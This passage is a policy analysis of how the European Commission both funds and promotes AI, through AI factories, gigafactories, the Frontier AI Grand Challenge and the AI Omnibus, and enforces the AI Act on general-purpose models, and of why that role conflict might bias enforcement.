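# The European Commission as promoter and regulator of AI

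## The Commission's tasks under the AI Act

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, both promotes and regulates artificial intelligence. It funds AI research and computing sites and encourages businesses and public services to adopt AI. Since 2 August 2026, it has also had the power to investigate and fine the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Critics argue that the Commission will hesitate to punish these companies because it wants them to invest in Europe. Some would move enforcement to an independent agency, while others doubt that a new agency would enforce the rules any better.

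The Commission's roles as promoter and regulator of AI were both in the news in the summer of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported the start of enforcement, billions of euros in fines on large technology companies, and record investment in AI infrastructure inside the EU. Two months earlier, *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026) had covered the appointment of Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of the industrial group Siemens, as the Commission's adviser on industrial uses of AI. That criticism concerned a personal conflict of interest, meaning a private stake that could sway an individual official or adviser. The larger dispute is about a role conflict, meaning a clash between two tasks of the same institution, which remains even if every official is honest.

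### The Commission and its digital department

Few regulators have as many other jobs as the Commission. It proposes nearly all EU laws, which the European Parliament and the Council (where ministers of the 27 member states sit) then amend and adopt. It also runs spending programmes, negotiates trade agreements for the Union, and in certain fields enforces the law itself rather than leaving enforcement to national authorities. Competition law is the best known of these fields.

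The College of Commissioners, led by President Ursula von der Leyen, heads the Commission and has one member from each member state. Each commissioner has a portfolio, but the College makes decisions collectively, by majority if it votes, and all its members are responsible for the decisions. Permanent departments called directorates-general do the daily work.

The European Commission's department for digital policy is the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, or DG CONNECT. Its officials write on the Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology* page that they "support, fund and regulate" digital technologies. They want Europe to lead in AI innovation, and they enforce the EU's rules on online platforms, digital markets and AI. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, whose portfolio covers "tech sovereignty, security and democracy", is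 politically responsible for the department. Tech sovereignty roughly means making Europe less dependent on foreign technology. Virkkunen is therefore responsible both for building up a European AI industry and for bringing any proposed fine on an AI developer to her colleagues.

### One office for both tasks

The AI Office handles DG CONNECT's work on AI. The Commission created it in January 2024, half a year before the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force. The office's founding text, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24.1.2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), covers both the promotion and the regulation of AI. Its recitals, the opening paragraphs that give the reasons for the decision, present the AI Act as one of several measures serving the "twin objective of promoting the uptake of AI and of addressing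 the risks".

The operative articles likewise give the AI Office both regulatory and promotional tasks. Under Article 2(1) the Office implements and enforces the AI Act. For this purpose, Article 3 has it develop tests for the capabilities of AI models, watch for unforeseen risks, investigate possible infringements and help prepare the Commission's decisions. Article 2(2) also tasks it with supporting the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI, contributing to the EU's competitiveness and economic growth, and promoting "innovation ecosystems" together with companies and start-ups. Under Article 4 it sets up forums in which AI developers help draw up codes of practice, so it cooperates with companies that it may also have to investigate.

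The decision's articles put enforcement first and call the other tasks "additional", which one could read as a ranking. But the decision has no rule for conflicts between enforcement and the other tasks, and none that separates the staff who promote AI from the staff who investigate. The Office follows the Commission's internal procedures and DG CONNECT's annual management plan.

The Office's money also comes from shared sources. Under Article 8, its officials come from DG CONNECT's existing staff. The administrative budget of the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for spreading digital technology, pays for its other employees, and the programme's "Artificial Intelligence" objective covers its operating costs. An evaluation of a dangerous model and a project to help firms adopt AI therefore draw on the same budget line. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026),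 known as the AI Omnibus, simplified and delayed parts of the AI Act. One of its recitals states that the Commission should give the Office adequate money and enough permanent expert staff for enforcement. However, lawmakers named no sum and created no separate enforcement budget, and a recital does not bind the Commission in the way an article does.

The AI Office grew out of the Commission's existing AI unit (Kroet, 2024). Its first head, Lucilla Sioli, had until then been the director for AI and digital industry. The officials who had been writing the AI Act and funding AI projects continued to do both, and gained an enforcement role.

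In law, the AI Office is barely distinct from the Commission. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, notes that the AI Act defines the Office as the "Commission's function of contributing to the implementation, monitoring and supervision" of AI. The Office is therefore not a separate body and has no legal personality, so it cannot own property, go to court or take a binding decision in its own name. A company that wants to challenge a fine has to sue the Commission. The Office's director is a Commission official within the ordinary hierarchy. By contrast, a decentralised agency such as the European Medicines Agency has legal personality and its own management board.

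In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) compared three ways to organise this work: placing it inside a Commission department, giving it to an agency at arm's length, or dividing it between the two. They preferred dividing it, which they considered the most robust option. The EU uses the first design for the most capable models, and they associate that design with the greatest control by the Commission. Article 88 of the AI Act requires the Commission to entrust the supervision of these models to the AI Office, but the Commission keeps the right to organise its own services, so the College could move the enforcement staff into a different department without a new law. Taking the powers out of the Commission altogether would require amending the Act, and the reviews scheduled for 2028 and 2029 are an obvious occasion to do so.

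### Which models, which duties, which powers

Most of the AI Act's rules concern AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or a safety component in a machine, and national authorities enforce most of those rules. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build them into many products. Marcelin gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples.

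Some of these models also count as posing systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm on the scale of a whole society, for instance to public security or democratic processes. The classification depends on a model's capability, which the Act presumes is high enough if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary calculations by which computing work is usually measured. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would pass that threshold in under twelve days. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel that advises it, and a developer can contest the classification. The Commission can change the thresholds by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that stands unless Parliament or the Council objects. Novelli and colleagues welcomed that flexibility because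 they thought that smaller but more capable models were quickly making the 10^25 figure outdated. These powers also give the Commission discretion over who has to follow the strictest rules, before any investigation begins.

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts some open-source models from some of these duties. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The duties under both articles have applied since August 2025 and cover models put on the EU market, wherever the company has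 its headquarters. The Commission could not fine companies for breaking them during the first year.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information, require access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to correct a breach or reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. It can fine a developer for breaking the rules, intentionally or through negligence, and for withholding information, refusing access to the model or ignoring an order. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), so the fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

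Shortly before the powers took effect, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) laid down the procedure and made clear how far access can go. The Commission can ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour), and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also tell the developer to switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' activity. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before formally opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and what appears at first sight to be an infringement.

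The AI Omnibus also extended the Office's supervision to many AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and to systems embedded in the largest online platforms and search engines.

### How the Commission prepares and adopts a fine

A case starts in one of the AI Office's units. In May 2026 the Office had six, along with a lead scientific adviser and an adviser for international affairs, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page. Two of the units do most of the enforcement. The Regulation and Compliance unit contributes to investigations and handles sanctions, and the AI Safety unit identifies systemic risks in very capable models, as EUbusiness reported when the Commission presented the Office's structure. Judging by their names, the other four work mainly on promotion: Excellence in AI and Robotics, AI Innovation and Policy Coordination,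 AI for Societal Good, and AI in Health and Life Science. A unit that coordinates policy will also deal with regulation, but most officials at this level work largely on either regulation or promotion.

The units are separate only below the level of director. All six belong to the same directorate, whose director, Sioli, is responsible for both regulating and promoting AI. According to her official biography, published by a health research partnership on whose governing board she sits (IHI's *Lucilla SIOLI Bio*), she is in charge of implementing the AI Act, the AI Continent Action Plan and the Apply AI strategy. The last two are the Commission's main programmes for building and spreading AI in Europe. The director-general of DG CONNECT, who is above her, and Virkkunen, who is above the director-general, have the same combination of responsibilities on a larger scale. A head of unit can recommend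 a fine, but everyone with the authority to rewrite or hold back the draft is also responsible for AI investment and uptake. By contrast, a cartel case stays in a department dedicated to competition until it reaches the commissioner.

The investigators can use their powers to obtain information and access to models before there is a formal case. The Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026. If the evidence suggests an infringement, the Commission may open proceedings and then send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can also ask to see the Commission's file, with protection for other companies' business secrets. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each new investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, not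 counting time spent in court.

The Commission may bring in outside experts to evaluate a model. It must then check their independence by looking at whether they share ownership, management or staff with a developer, and at any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. These checks guard against personal conflicts of interest. The implementing regulation has no equivalent rule for role conflict, which would cover what else the officials in charge of the case may be responsible for.

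Once the Office has drafted a decision, the draft goes through the Commission's ordinary procedures. The Legal Service examines the text, and other interested departments can comment, which could well include the trade department in a case against an American company. Virkkunen then puts the proposal to the College. The College can authorise a single commissioner or a senior official to take smaller steps on its behalf. However, in a 1994 judgment on a cartel of plastics producers, the Court of Justice held that the commissioners must themselves adopt both the ruling and the reasoning of a decision that finds an infringement of competition law. The same logic would apply to a decision to fine an AI developer, so 27 politicians have the final say. Most of them have portfolios unrelated to AI safety, and some, such as the commissioner for trade, have their own reasons to care which company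 is fined.

The developer can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has unlimited jurisdiction to cancel, reduce or increase it. This gives developers strong protection against unfair or badly reasoned fines, but does much less when the Commission fails to propose a fine at all. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission "may" open proceedings against the developer of a general-purpose model, but it has no deadline for deciding and no general duty to explain why it has not opened them. If it opens a case and then drops it, it must close the case by a formal decision, and must first hear the complainant if the case began with a complaint from a company that builds on the model. Lawmakers set stricter rules for the AI systems that the Office supervises. When a national authority asks the Office to act against such a system, the Office has four months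 to say whether it will and, if not, why not.

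## How the Commission promotes AI

The Commission promotes AI by helping to pay for computing sites, giving computing time to model developers, funding the adoption of AI in other industries, and proposing lighter rules. It has announced large sums, but at the end of 2026 much of the money still depended on private investors or on an EU budget that lawmakers had yet to adopt. Some of the help goes to companies that the AI Office supervises, but much of it goes to other recipients.

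### InvestAI and the AI Continent Action Plan

Von der Leyen announced InvestAI at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. It aimed to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe, including €20 billion for AI gigafactories, which are very large computing sites for training advanced models. Private companies and investors had pledged about €150 billion of the total. InvestAI is a political initiative rather than a fund that companies can apply to, and the Commission depends on private investors to meet its public target.

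The AI Continent Action Plan followed in April 2025 and covers computing sites, data, skills and the uptake of AI. Legally, it is a communication, a policy document that the Commission adopts on its own and that does not bind companies or member states. Each measure needs a separate budget and often a separate law. The Brussels Times reported that when the Commission marked the plan's first anniversary, it pointed to new computing capacity, funding calls and its proposal for the AI Omnibus. The Commission therefore counts lighter AI rules among its measures for promoting AI.

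### AI factories

An AI factory is a hub around a publicly funded supercomputer, where researchers and start-ups get computing time and technical help. The EU counted 19 in April 2026, plus 13 smaller "antennas" that widen access in other regions. Virkkunen said that some of the factories were still under construction, according to *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*, Diário de Notícias' report on her visit to Lisbon in November 2026.

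The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, buys and runs the supercomputers. It is a partnership of the EU, participating countries and private members, with its own legal personality. The Commission represents the EU on its governing board. The EU and the participating countries planned to spend about €10 billion on supercomputers and AI factories between 2021 and 2027. Through EuroHPC, the Commission in effect hosts companies and researchers who train models on public machines.

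Several of these users develop the kind of model that the AI Office supervises. According to EuroHPC JU's *Domyn Edge*, the Italian company Domyn received five million node hours on the Leonardo supercomputer in July 2025 to develop a small language model. A node is one of the many computers that make up the supercomputer. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a research project for open European language models, announced that it had obtained over 10 million GPU hours on four supercomputers. GPUs are the chips that do most AI training. An earlier competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge, gave four start-ups and small companies a total of €1 million and 8 million computing hours, according to the EU's research database CORDIS. One of them, Dragon LLM, later designed a new model architecture, which the Commission's website promoted under the headline *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture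 developed on EuroHPC supercomputers*. All these recipients are European, and none is among the companies with the most capable models.

### Gigafactories

The gigafactories are much bigger, and private consortia are to build and operate them. The Commission estimates that each will need at least €4–5 billion in investment. Regulation 2026/150, adopted in early 2026, lets EuroHPC support a site either by contributing to the cost of its computing equipment or by promising to buy computing time. EuroHPC chose to buy time. According to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the think tank Open Future, the EU's purchases may not exceed 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match them.

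A consortium has to build with its own money, because the public side pays for each phase only after accepting the finished work, according to non-binding information slides on the Polish government's website, gov.pl. The Commission is more like a large customer that has ordered in advance than a shareholder. It will not own the site, but its plan will fail if the operator cannot find enough other customers.

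The tender has separate lots for medium-sized and large sites. The amounts in the table come from The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The processor numbers come from multiplying the 25,000 processors that Agence Europe reported for Europe's most powerful AI factory by the multiples in ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*.

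| | Lot 1 (medium-sized sites) | Lot 2 (large sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| EU money per project, first phase | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| EU money per project, second phase | up to €400 million more | up to €800 million more |
| Advanced processors by the second phase | at least 75,000 | at least 100,000 |
| Deadline for bids, as of late November 2026 | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

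If every place is filled, the EU's share comes to €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. National money doubles that to €10 billion, and the Commission hopes that private investors will add at least €20 billion. However, the EU has committed only the first billion. The rest depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and is still under negotiation. When it opened the call, EuroHPC JU (2026) acknowledged that the "bulk of the funds" would come from that budget.

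The timetable has slipped repeatedly. In 2025 EuroHPC JU planned to open the official call in the fourth quarter of that year, but it opened on 30 July 2026, with a deadline of 12 November. A week before that deadline, EuroHPC gave bidders for medium-sized sites until February. The extension was meant to give member states time to complete their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Bidders for large sites got until 3 December and then, as El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reported, until 30 December. Virkkunen called the delay very regrettable in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) and hoped that projects could start within a year. At the end of November 2026, EuroHPC had selected no gigafactory and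 expected to award the contracts in early 2027.

Demand may be a problem as well as money. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays another outlet's interviews with three unnamed participants in the application process, who doubted that enough companies would rent computing power to train their own models. They also pointed out that the 34 per cent public share (17 from the EU and 17 from member states) applies only to the cost of the chips, not to buildings, staff or electricity. This is second-hand evidence from people with an interest in better terms. But EuroHPC seems to share some of their worry about demand, because it allows very large foreign customers to use part of a site in its early years.

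### Who takes part in the gigafactory bids

The tender is still open, and only some of the bidders are publicly known. The Spanish consortium, which is competing for a large site, consists of the Spanish and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the construction group ACS, Telefónica and Multiverse Computing, which compresses AI models so that they need less hardware. Multiverse is the only specialist AI company in the consortium, which includes no leading American model developer. Portugal has been negotiating a joint bid with Spain.

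American companies still have a place as suppliers. The Commission signed letters of intent with the chip designers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the winning consortia, and linked the letters to the EU's trade deal with the United States. Stan (2026) noted in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the chips will remain American, despite the aim of making Europe less dependent on foreign technology. Selling chips does not bring a company under the AI Office's supervision, since the AI Act regulates models and systems. Nvidia is a partial exception because it also publishes its own language models.

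The tender documents allow "hyperscalers", the operators of the largest cloud services, to act as anchor customers, whose long contracts make a site commercially viable. Hyperscalers may also run their services there outside some of the sovereignty conditions. Bidders who depend on a few such customers must present a plan for attracting more European customers. Open Future objects that the companies with enough demand to fill a gigafactory will probably be the ones Europe wants to depend on less. It cites the Commission's own finding that new data centre capacity often goes to Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

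This is the most direct way a gigafactory could tie the Commission's plans to a frontier developer, a company that develops the most capable general-purpose models. If Google, for example, rented a large share of a site, the success of a flagship EU project would depend partly on Google as a customer. At the end of November 2026, the tender rules allowed this, but no site had been awarded and no such contract was known.

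European companies are lobbying against that outcome. The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 AI companies, supports the gigafactories but asks for sovereignty to count in the selection. The forum addressed it to EuroHPC's governing board and to DG CONNECT, the Commission department that includes the AI Office.

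### Apply AI

The Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 focuses on the use of AI rather than its development. Like the Action Plan, it is a communication, and its funding comes from existing EU programmes. By April 2026 it had led to dozens of funding calls worth up to €1 billion in total, for strategic sectors and for projects such as a network of medical screening centres that use AI.

Most of the recipients are customers of the companies that the AI Office supervises, rather than those companies themselves. A hospital that adopts AI with EU support may well buy a product that runs on an American model, so part of the benefit would go indirectly to a frontier developer. The Commission's interest in this programme is general. It wants more organisations to use AI, and this does not depend on any single developer.

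The strategy also contributed to changing the AI Act. From April to June 2025 the Commission held a public consultation on Apply AI and included questions about difficulties with the rules in the same questionnaire. It later listed the answers among the evidence for the AI Omnibus.

### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The Frontier AI Grand Challenge goes furthest in making the Commission the sponsor of a particular model. The Commission launched the competition with EuroHPC in February 2026, through an EU-funded project called AI-BOOST. The single winner receives up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year. Applicants had to be under EU control, which excludes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They also had to have experience with models of more than 100 billion parameters, comply fully with the AI Act and release the finished model openly, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST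 together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026).

In June 2026 the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by Domyn, to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages. One of its partners is the German research organisation Fraunhofer (Petryszyn, *Unia Europejska chce mieć swój ChatGPT*, 2026). Virkkunen said the project showed that Europe "can match the best while staying true to our values" (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

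EUROPA will come under the AI Office's supervision once Domyn puts it on the market, because it is a general-purpose model. Whether it will also count as a model with systemic risk, and so carry the Act's strictest duties, depends first of all on its training compute. A common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where tokens are the fragments of text from which a model learns. The model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. In a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, 400 billion parameters mean about 2.4 × 10^12 operations per token. Such a model reaches the threshold of 10^25 operations after about 4.2 trillion tokens. That is not much by current standards. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens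 in 2024, which works out at more than three times the threshold.

However, EUROPA will probably not be dense. The Commission asked for a capacity "equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters" and recommended a mixture-of-experts design, in which the model has many sub-networks but uses only a few of them for each token (*Turning strategy into action*, 2026). EUROPA's developers intend to use this design, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. The formula would then apply only to the active parameters. If a tenth of the 400 billion were active, the model would need about 42 trillion tokens to pass the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion per token, and it reached about a third of the threshold. The size given in the Grand Challenge's rules is therefore not enough to support AI World's (2026) claim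 that a European frontier-scale model would cross the threshold.

The prize gives another way to estimate the compute. About 800 chips of the Nvidia H100 class, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would take a year to perform 10^25 operations. JUPITER, the largest of EuroHPC's supercomputers, has roughly 24,000 chips of a similar class, and 2.5 per cent of that number is 600. EuroHPC's other machines would add to this, so the full award could bring EUROPA close to the threshold. Domyn could go further with its own equipment, since it says it is building a large supercomputer with Nvidia and the United Arab Emirates (Domyn, 2026).

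Domyn would have to meet the extra safety duties if its model exceeded the threshold, but would otherwise be exempt from much of the documentation because the model will be open. The Commission could still designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, which would also end the open-source exemption. Its guidance names autonomy and tool use as possible grounds. The AI Office would then be advising on the status of a model that the Commission had selected, supplied with computing time and praised in public. But the Commission also made compliance with the AI Act a condition of the prize, so a serious breach would embarrass it as well as Domyn.

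### The AI Omnibus

The Commission proposed lighter rules for AI in November 2025 with the AI Omnibus. Parliament and the Council adopted an amended version, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun to apply. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas, such as recruitment, or in regulated products, such as medical devices. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the duties for sensitive areas now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and those for products on 2 August 2028, a delay of a year.

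The Commission's main reason was that the system for applying these rules was not ready. Many member states had not designated their supervisory authorities, and the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow did not exist. The *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) argued that starting on time would raise costs and slow innovation. It estimated that all the changes together would save businesses and public authorities between €297 million and €433 million. Virkkunen had already called the national delays "a serious concern" in a progress report for the Commission on the first seven months of 2025. In the same report, she listed boosting AI among her priorities and called implementing digital rules her top priority.

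European Digital Rights and noyb, which campaign for privacy and other rights online, criticised the wider package of digital reforms as a rollback of fundamental rights. The EU's data protection authorities supported simplification in principle, but in a joint opinion of January 2026 they expressed concern about the delay and opposed a plan to drop the registration duty for companies that use AI in a high-risk area but have concluded that their own system is not high-risk. Without registration, outsiders would find it harder to notice when a company had wrongly exempted itself.

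The Commission's preparation of the law is also open to criticism. It carried out no full impact assessment because, it said, the amendments were "technical in nature" and there were no real alternatives to compare. This is hard to accept for a law that postponed the main protections for people whom an AI system might wrongly reject for a job. A shorter delay, or a delay only for the duties without standards, was an obvious alternative. The argument about missing standards is stronger, since companies can hardly prove that they comply with requirements nobody has yet made specific, but the Commission was partly responsible for having the system ready on time.

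Parliament and the Council removed some of the relief that the Commission had proposed. They kept the registration duty in a simpler form, and they softened companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, which the Commission had wanted to end. They also set fixed dates for the high-risk duties instead of linking the timing to the availability of standards, as the Commission had wanted, and added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. However, they added relief for AI in machinery by moving it out of most of the AI Act. The Commission is to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules instead.

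The law changed much less for frontier developers. Their duties as developers of general-purpose models continued without a break, and the Commission's power to fine them began on schedule. For systems already on the market that generate text, images, audio or video, companies, including frontier developers, got four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to mark the output as artificial. A frontier developer that also sells a high-risk system, for example for recruitment, benefits from the longer delay for those systems too.

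The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising additional AI systems. The Commission estimated in its proposal that the Office's new tasks would require 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff. Those tasks include both the additional supervision and a "regulatory sandbox", a scheme in which companies can try out new AI systems under supervision, with priority for smaller firms.

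## The argument that promotion weakens enforcement

Critics of the Commission's double role fear enforcement bias, meaning that the Commission will act against an AI developer less often, or more often, than the law and the evidence warrant. Promotion is only one possible cause of this bias. Distinguishing the causes helps because a remedy for one may not address another.

### Role conflict and its neighbours

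An official with a personal conflict of interest, such as shares in a developer, can sell the shares or hand the case to a colleague. Handing over the case does not resolve a role conflict, because the colleague works for the same institution with the same investment targets.

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. Companies can cause this by lobbying, offering jobs, or supplying expertise that the regulator lacks. Zenner and Koomen (2026) report in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* that the digital industry spent a record €151 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, up from €97 million in 2021. They also warn that authorities short of technical staff rely on outside experts who may have undisclosed ties to the companies. Unlike capture, a role conflict can bias a case without any company exerting influence, because the Commission has its own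 reasons for wanting AI investment.

The United States has openly demanded concessions on digital rules in return for relief from steel tariffs, according to *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a policy brief from the Brussels think tank Bruegel. The Commission faces this foreign pressure because it negotiates trade for the Union, and would face it even if it had never funded AI. Moving the AI Office's promotional units to another department might ease the role conflict, but it would not reduce US leverage.

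The causes can reinforce each other. A developer planning a large data centre in Europe can threaten not to build it, so the Commission's wish for investment gives lobbyists an argument they would otherwise lack.

### The argument step by step

The argument about promotion needs four premises:

1. Promoting AI gives the Commission a stake in the goodwill or success of AI developers.
2. Enforcing the AI Act against a developer can damage that stake.
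3. The same people weigh the stake against the case for enforcement.
4. No outside rule stops them from trading one against the other.

If all four premises hold, some developers that deserve a sanction will probably escape it. This can happen without anyone being corrupt or breaking the law, because the AI Act gives the Commission wide discretion over whom to investigate and how hard. But the argument needs every premise. For example, it fails if the Commission has no stake to protect, or if an outside rule is strict enough to stop the Commission from protecting it.

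### Theories of divided tasks and broken promises

Economists first worked out the problem for companies. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who gives a worker several tasks. The employer cannot observe effort directly, but can tie pay to imperfect measures of the results. Since the worker's attention is limited, a stronger reward for one task draws attention away from the others. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test does not measure.

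In the model, a worker who divides time between two tasks shifts attention from one to the other until this product is the same for both:

reward per unit of measured result × extra measured result per hour of attention.

If nobody can measure the results of one task, the worker gives it no more attention than he would if unpaid. The employer may then do best to weaken the reward for the measurable task too, in some cases by paying only a fixed wage. The employer can also take the competing task away. In the model, an employer with two workers does best to give one the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the easiest.

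In *Too Many Things to Do*, the legal scholar Biber (2009) applied this reasoning to American federal agencies, with Congress as the employer. He concluded that agencies tend to neglect goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. This can happen even when an agency shares Congress's aims and no industry has captured it, because Congress cannot be sure of the agency's aims and so rewards the results it can see. Congress has blunter tools than an employer, but it can cut an agency's budget or call its head to an unpleasant hearing.

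The AI Office's tasks differ in this way. Promotion has results that any journalist can check, such as sums pledged, processors installed and deadlines, and Virkkunen has had to answer publicly for the late gigafactories. The best result of safety enforcement is a prevented accident, which nobody can date or count. Some enforcement outputs, such as requests for information and fines, can be counted, but judging the Office by these could push it to pursue missing paperwork, which is easy to prove, rather than poor assessments of a model's dangers.

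The Office's founding decision lists enforcement first, but that does not settle much. Biber gives the example of the US National Park Service, which must put conservation before visitor facilities but still has to decide how much tourism to allow.

The argument assumes that the tasks compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their model leaves out complementary tasks, where work on one makes the other easier, and that it exaggerates how freely an employer can separate tasks. Biber expects an agency to perform complementary goals well together. The argument therefore depends largely on whether enforcement and promotion conflict, and the Commission denies that they do.

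Another body of theory is about whether governments can commit to long-term policies. The political scientist Majone (2000) argued in *The Credibility Crisis of Community Regulation* that the Commission was acquiring a weakness of elected governments, which cannot bind themselves or their successors to the policies they announce. He thought that as the Commission became more political and more dependent on Parliament, companies and citizens would have less reason to trust it to enforce the rules even-handedly. He saw signs of this in competition cases, where commissioners responsible for industry could argue and vote against a prohibition.

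Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, explains the underlying problem, which economists call time inconsistency. A policy that looks best in advance may no longer look best when it has to be carried out, and the people it is meant to influence can anticipate this. Before a developer releases a model, the Commission wants it to expect a fine for neglecting safety. Once European companies have built products on the model, punishing the developer becomes less attractive.

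Suppose a proper risk assessment costs €50 million and the fine for skipping it is €300 million. A developer that cares only about money will do the assessment if it thinks the chance of being fined is above one in six. If it expects the Commission to impose the fine only rarely, it will skip the assessment. A reputation for leniency can therefore lead developers to skip assessments even before any official has dropped a case.

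Governments often respond to this problem by delegating enforcement to an independent agency. But *Same, But Different* (Gilardi, 2007) argues that delegation makes a promise more credible only if the agency is not prone to the same changes of mind as the body that delegates, and that body has no opportunity to influence the agency's decisions. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it cannot meet the second condition.

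Credible enforcement can also attract investment. When European governments opened their electricity and telecoms markets, they had to persuade private investors that regulators would not favour the former state monopolies. Gilardi gives this as one reason they set up independent regulators. An American company considering building a data centre in Europe may want a similar assurance that the Commission will not favour its European competitors.

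### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how a second task can change a decision. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let *B* be the safety benefit of acting against a developer and *c* the administrative cost, both in the same units. An authority whose only task is safety acts if

B > c.

An authority that also promotes the industry takes account of *L*, the loss to its industrial goals, and gives that loss a weight *w*. It acts if

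B > c + wL.

If B = 100, c = 20 and L = 200, the authority with one task acts, since 100 is more than 20. For the authority with two tasks, the right-hand side is 20 + 200w, which reaches 100 when w is 0.4. At that weight or above, this authority does not act against the developer, even though it counts the safety benefit in full and, at w = 0.4, only two-fifths of the industrial loss.

*L* can also be negative. For example, a fine on a foreign developer might help a European competitor and so advance the authority's industrial goals. With L = −150 and w = 0.4, the right-hand side is 20 − 60 = −40. The authority then acts even when B is zero, meaning that the action makes nobody safer. The table shows how large the safety benefit must be before the authority acts.

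| Weight on industrial goals (w) | Action harms them (L = 200) | No effect (L = 0) | Action helps them (L = −150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 20 | above 20 | above 20 |
| 0.2 | above 60 | above 20 | above −10 |
| 0.4 | above 100 | above 20 | above −40 |

So the same weight on industrial goals can make the authority too lenient towards one company and too harsh towards another. Bruegel fears both that the Commission will give in to American pressure and that it will penalise foreign companies in the mistaken belief that this makes Europe less dependent on their technology. Bruegel adds that systemic risk is still vague in practice, which could make the AI Act easier to use for political ends.

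The seriousness of the case also matters. If B were 1,000 and L still 200, the authority would act unless w reached 4.9. An authority with two tasks would therefore probably punish a very dangerous breach much as any other authority would, and err mostly in moderately serious cases.

Parliament and the Council already weighed safety against innovation when they wrote the duties and capped the fines. If the Commission weighs them again in each case, the law becomes softer for the companies the Commission needs. An economist might object that a sensible authority should count the industrial loss, perhaps even in full, since jobs and useful products matter as well as safety. The objection has some merit, because an authority that thinks only of safety could order the withdrawal of a model that hospitals depend on and do more harm than good. But *L* is the loss to the Commission's own goals,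 so it may include the embarrassment of missing an investment target and need not match the loss to society.

### What the Commission stands to lose

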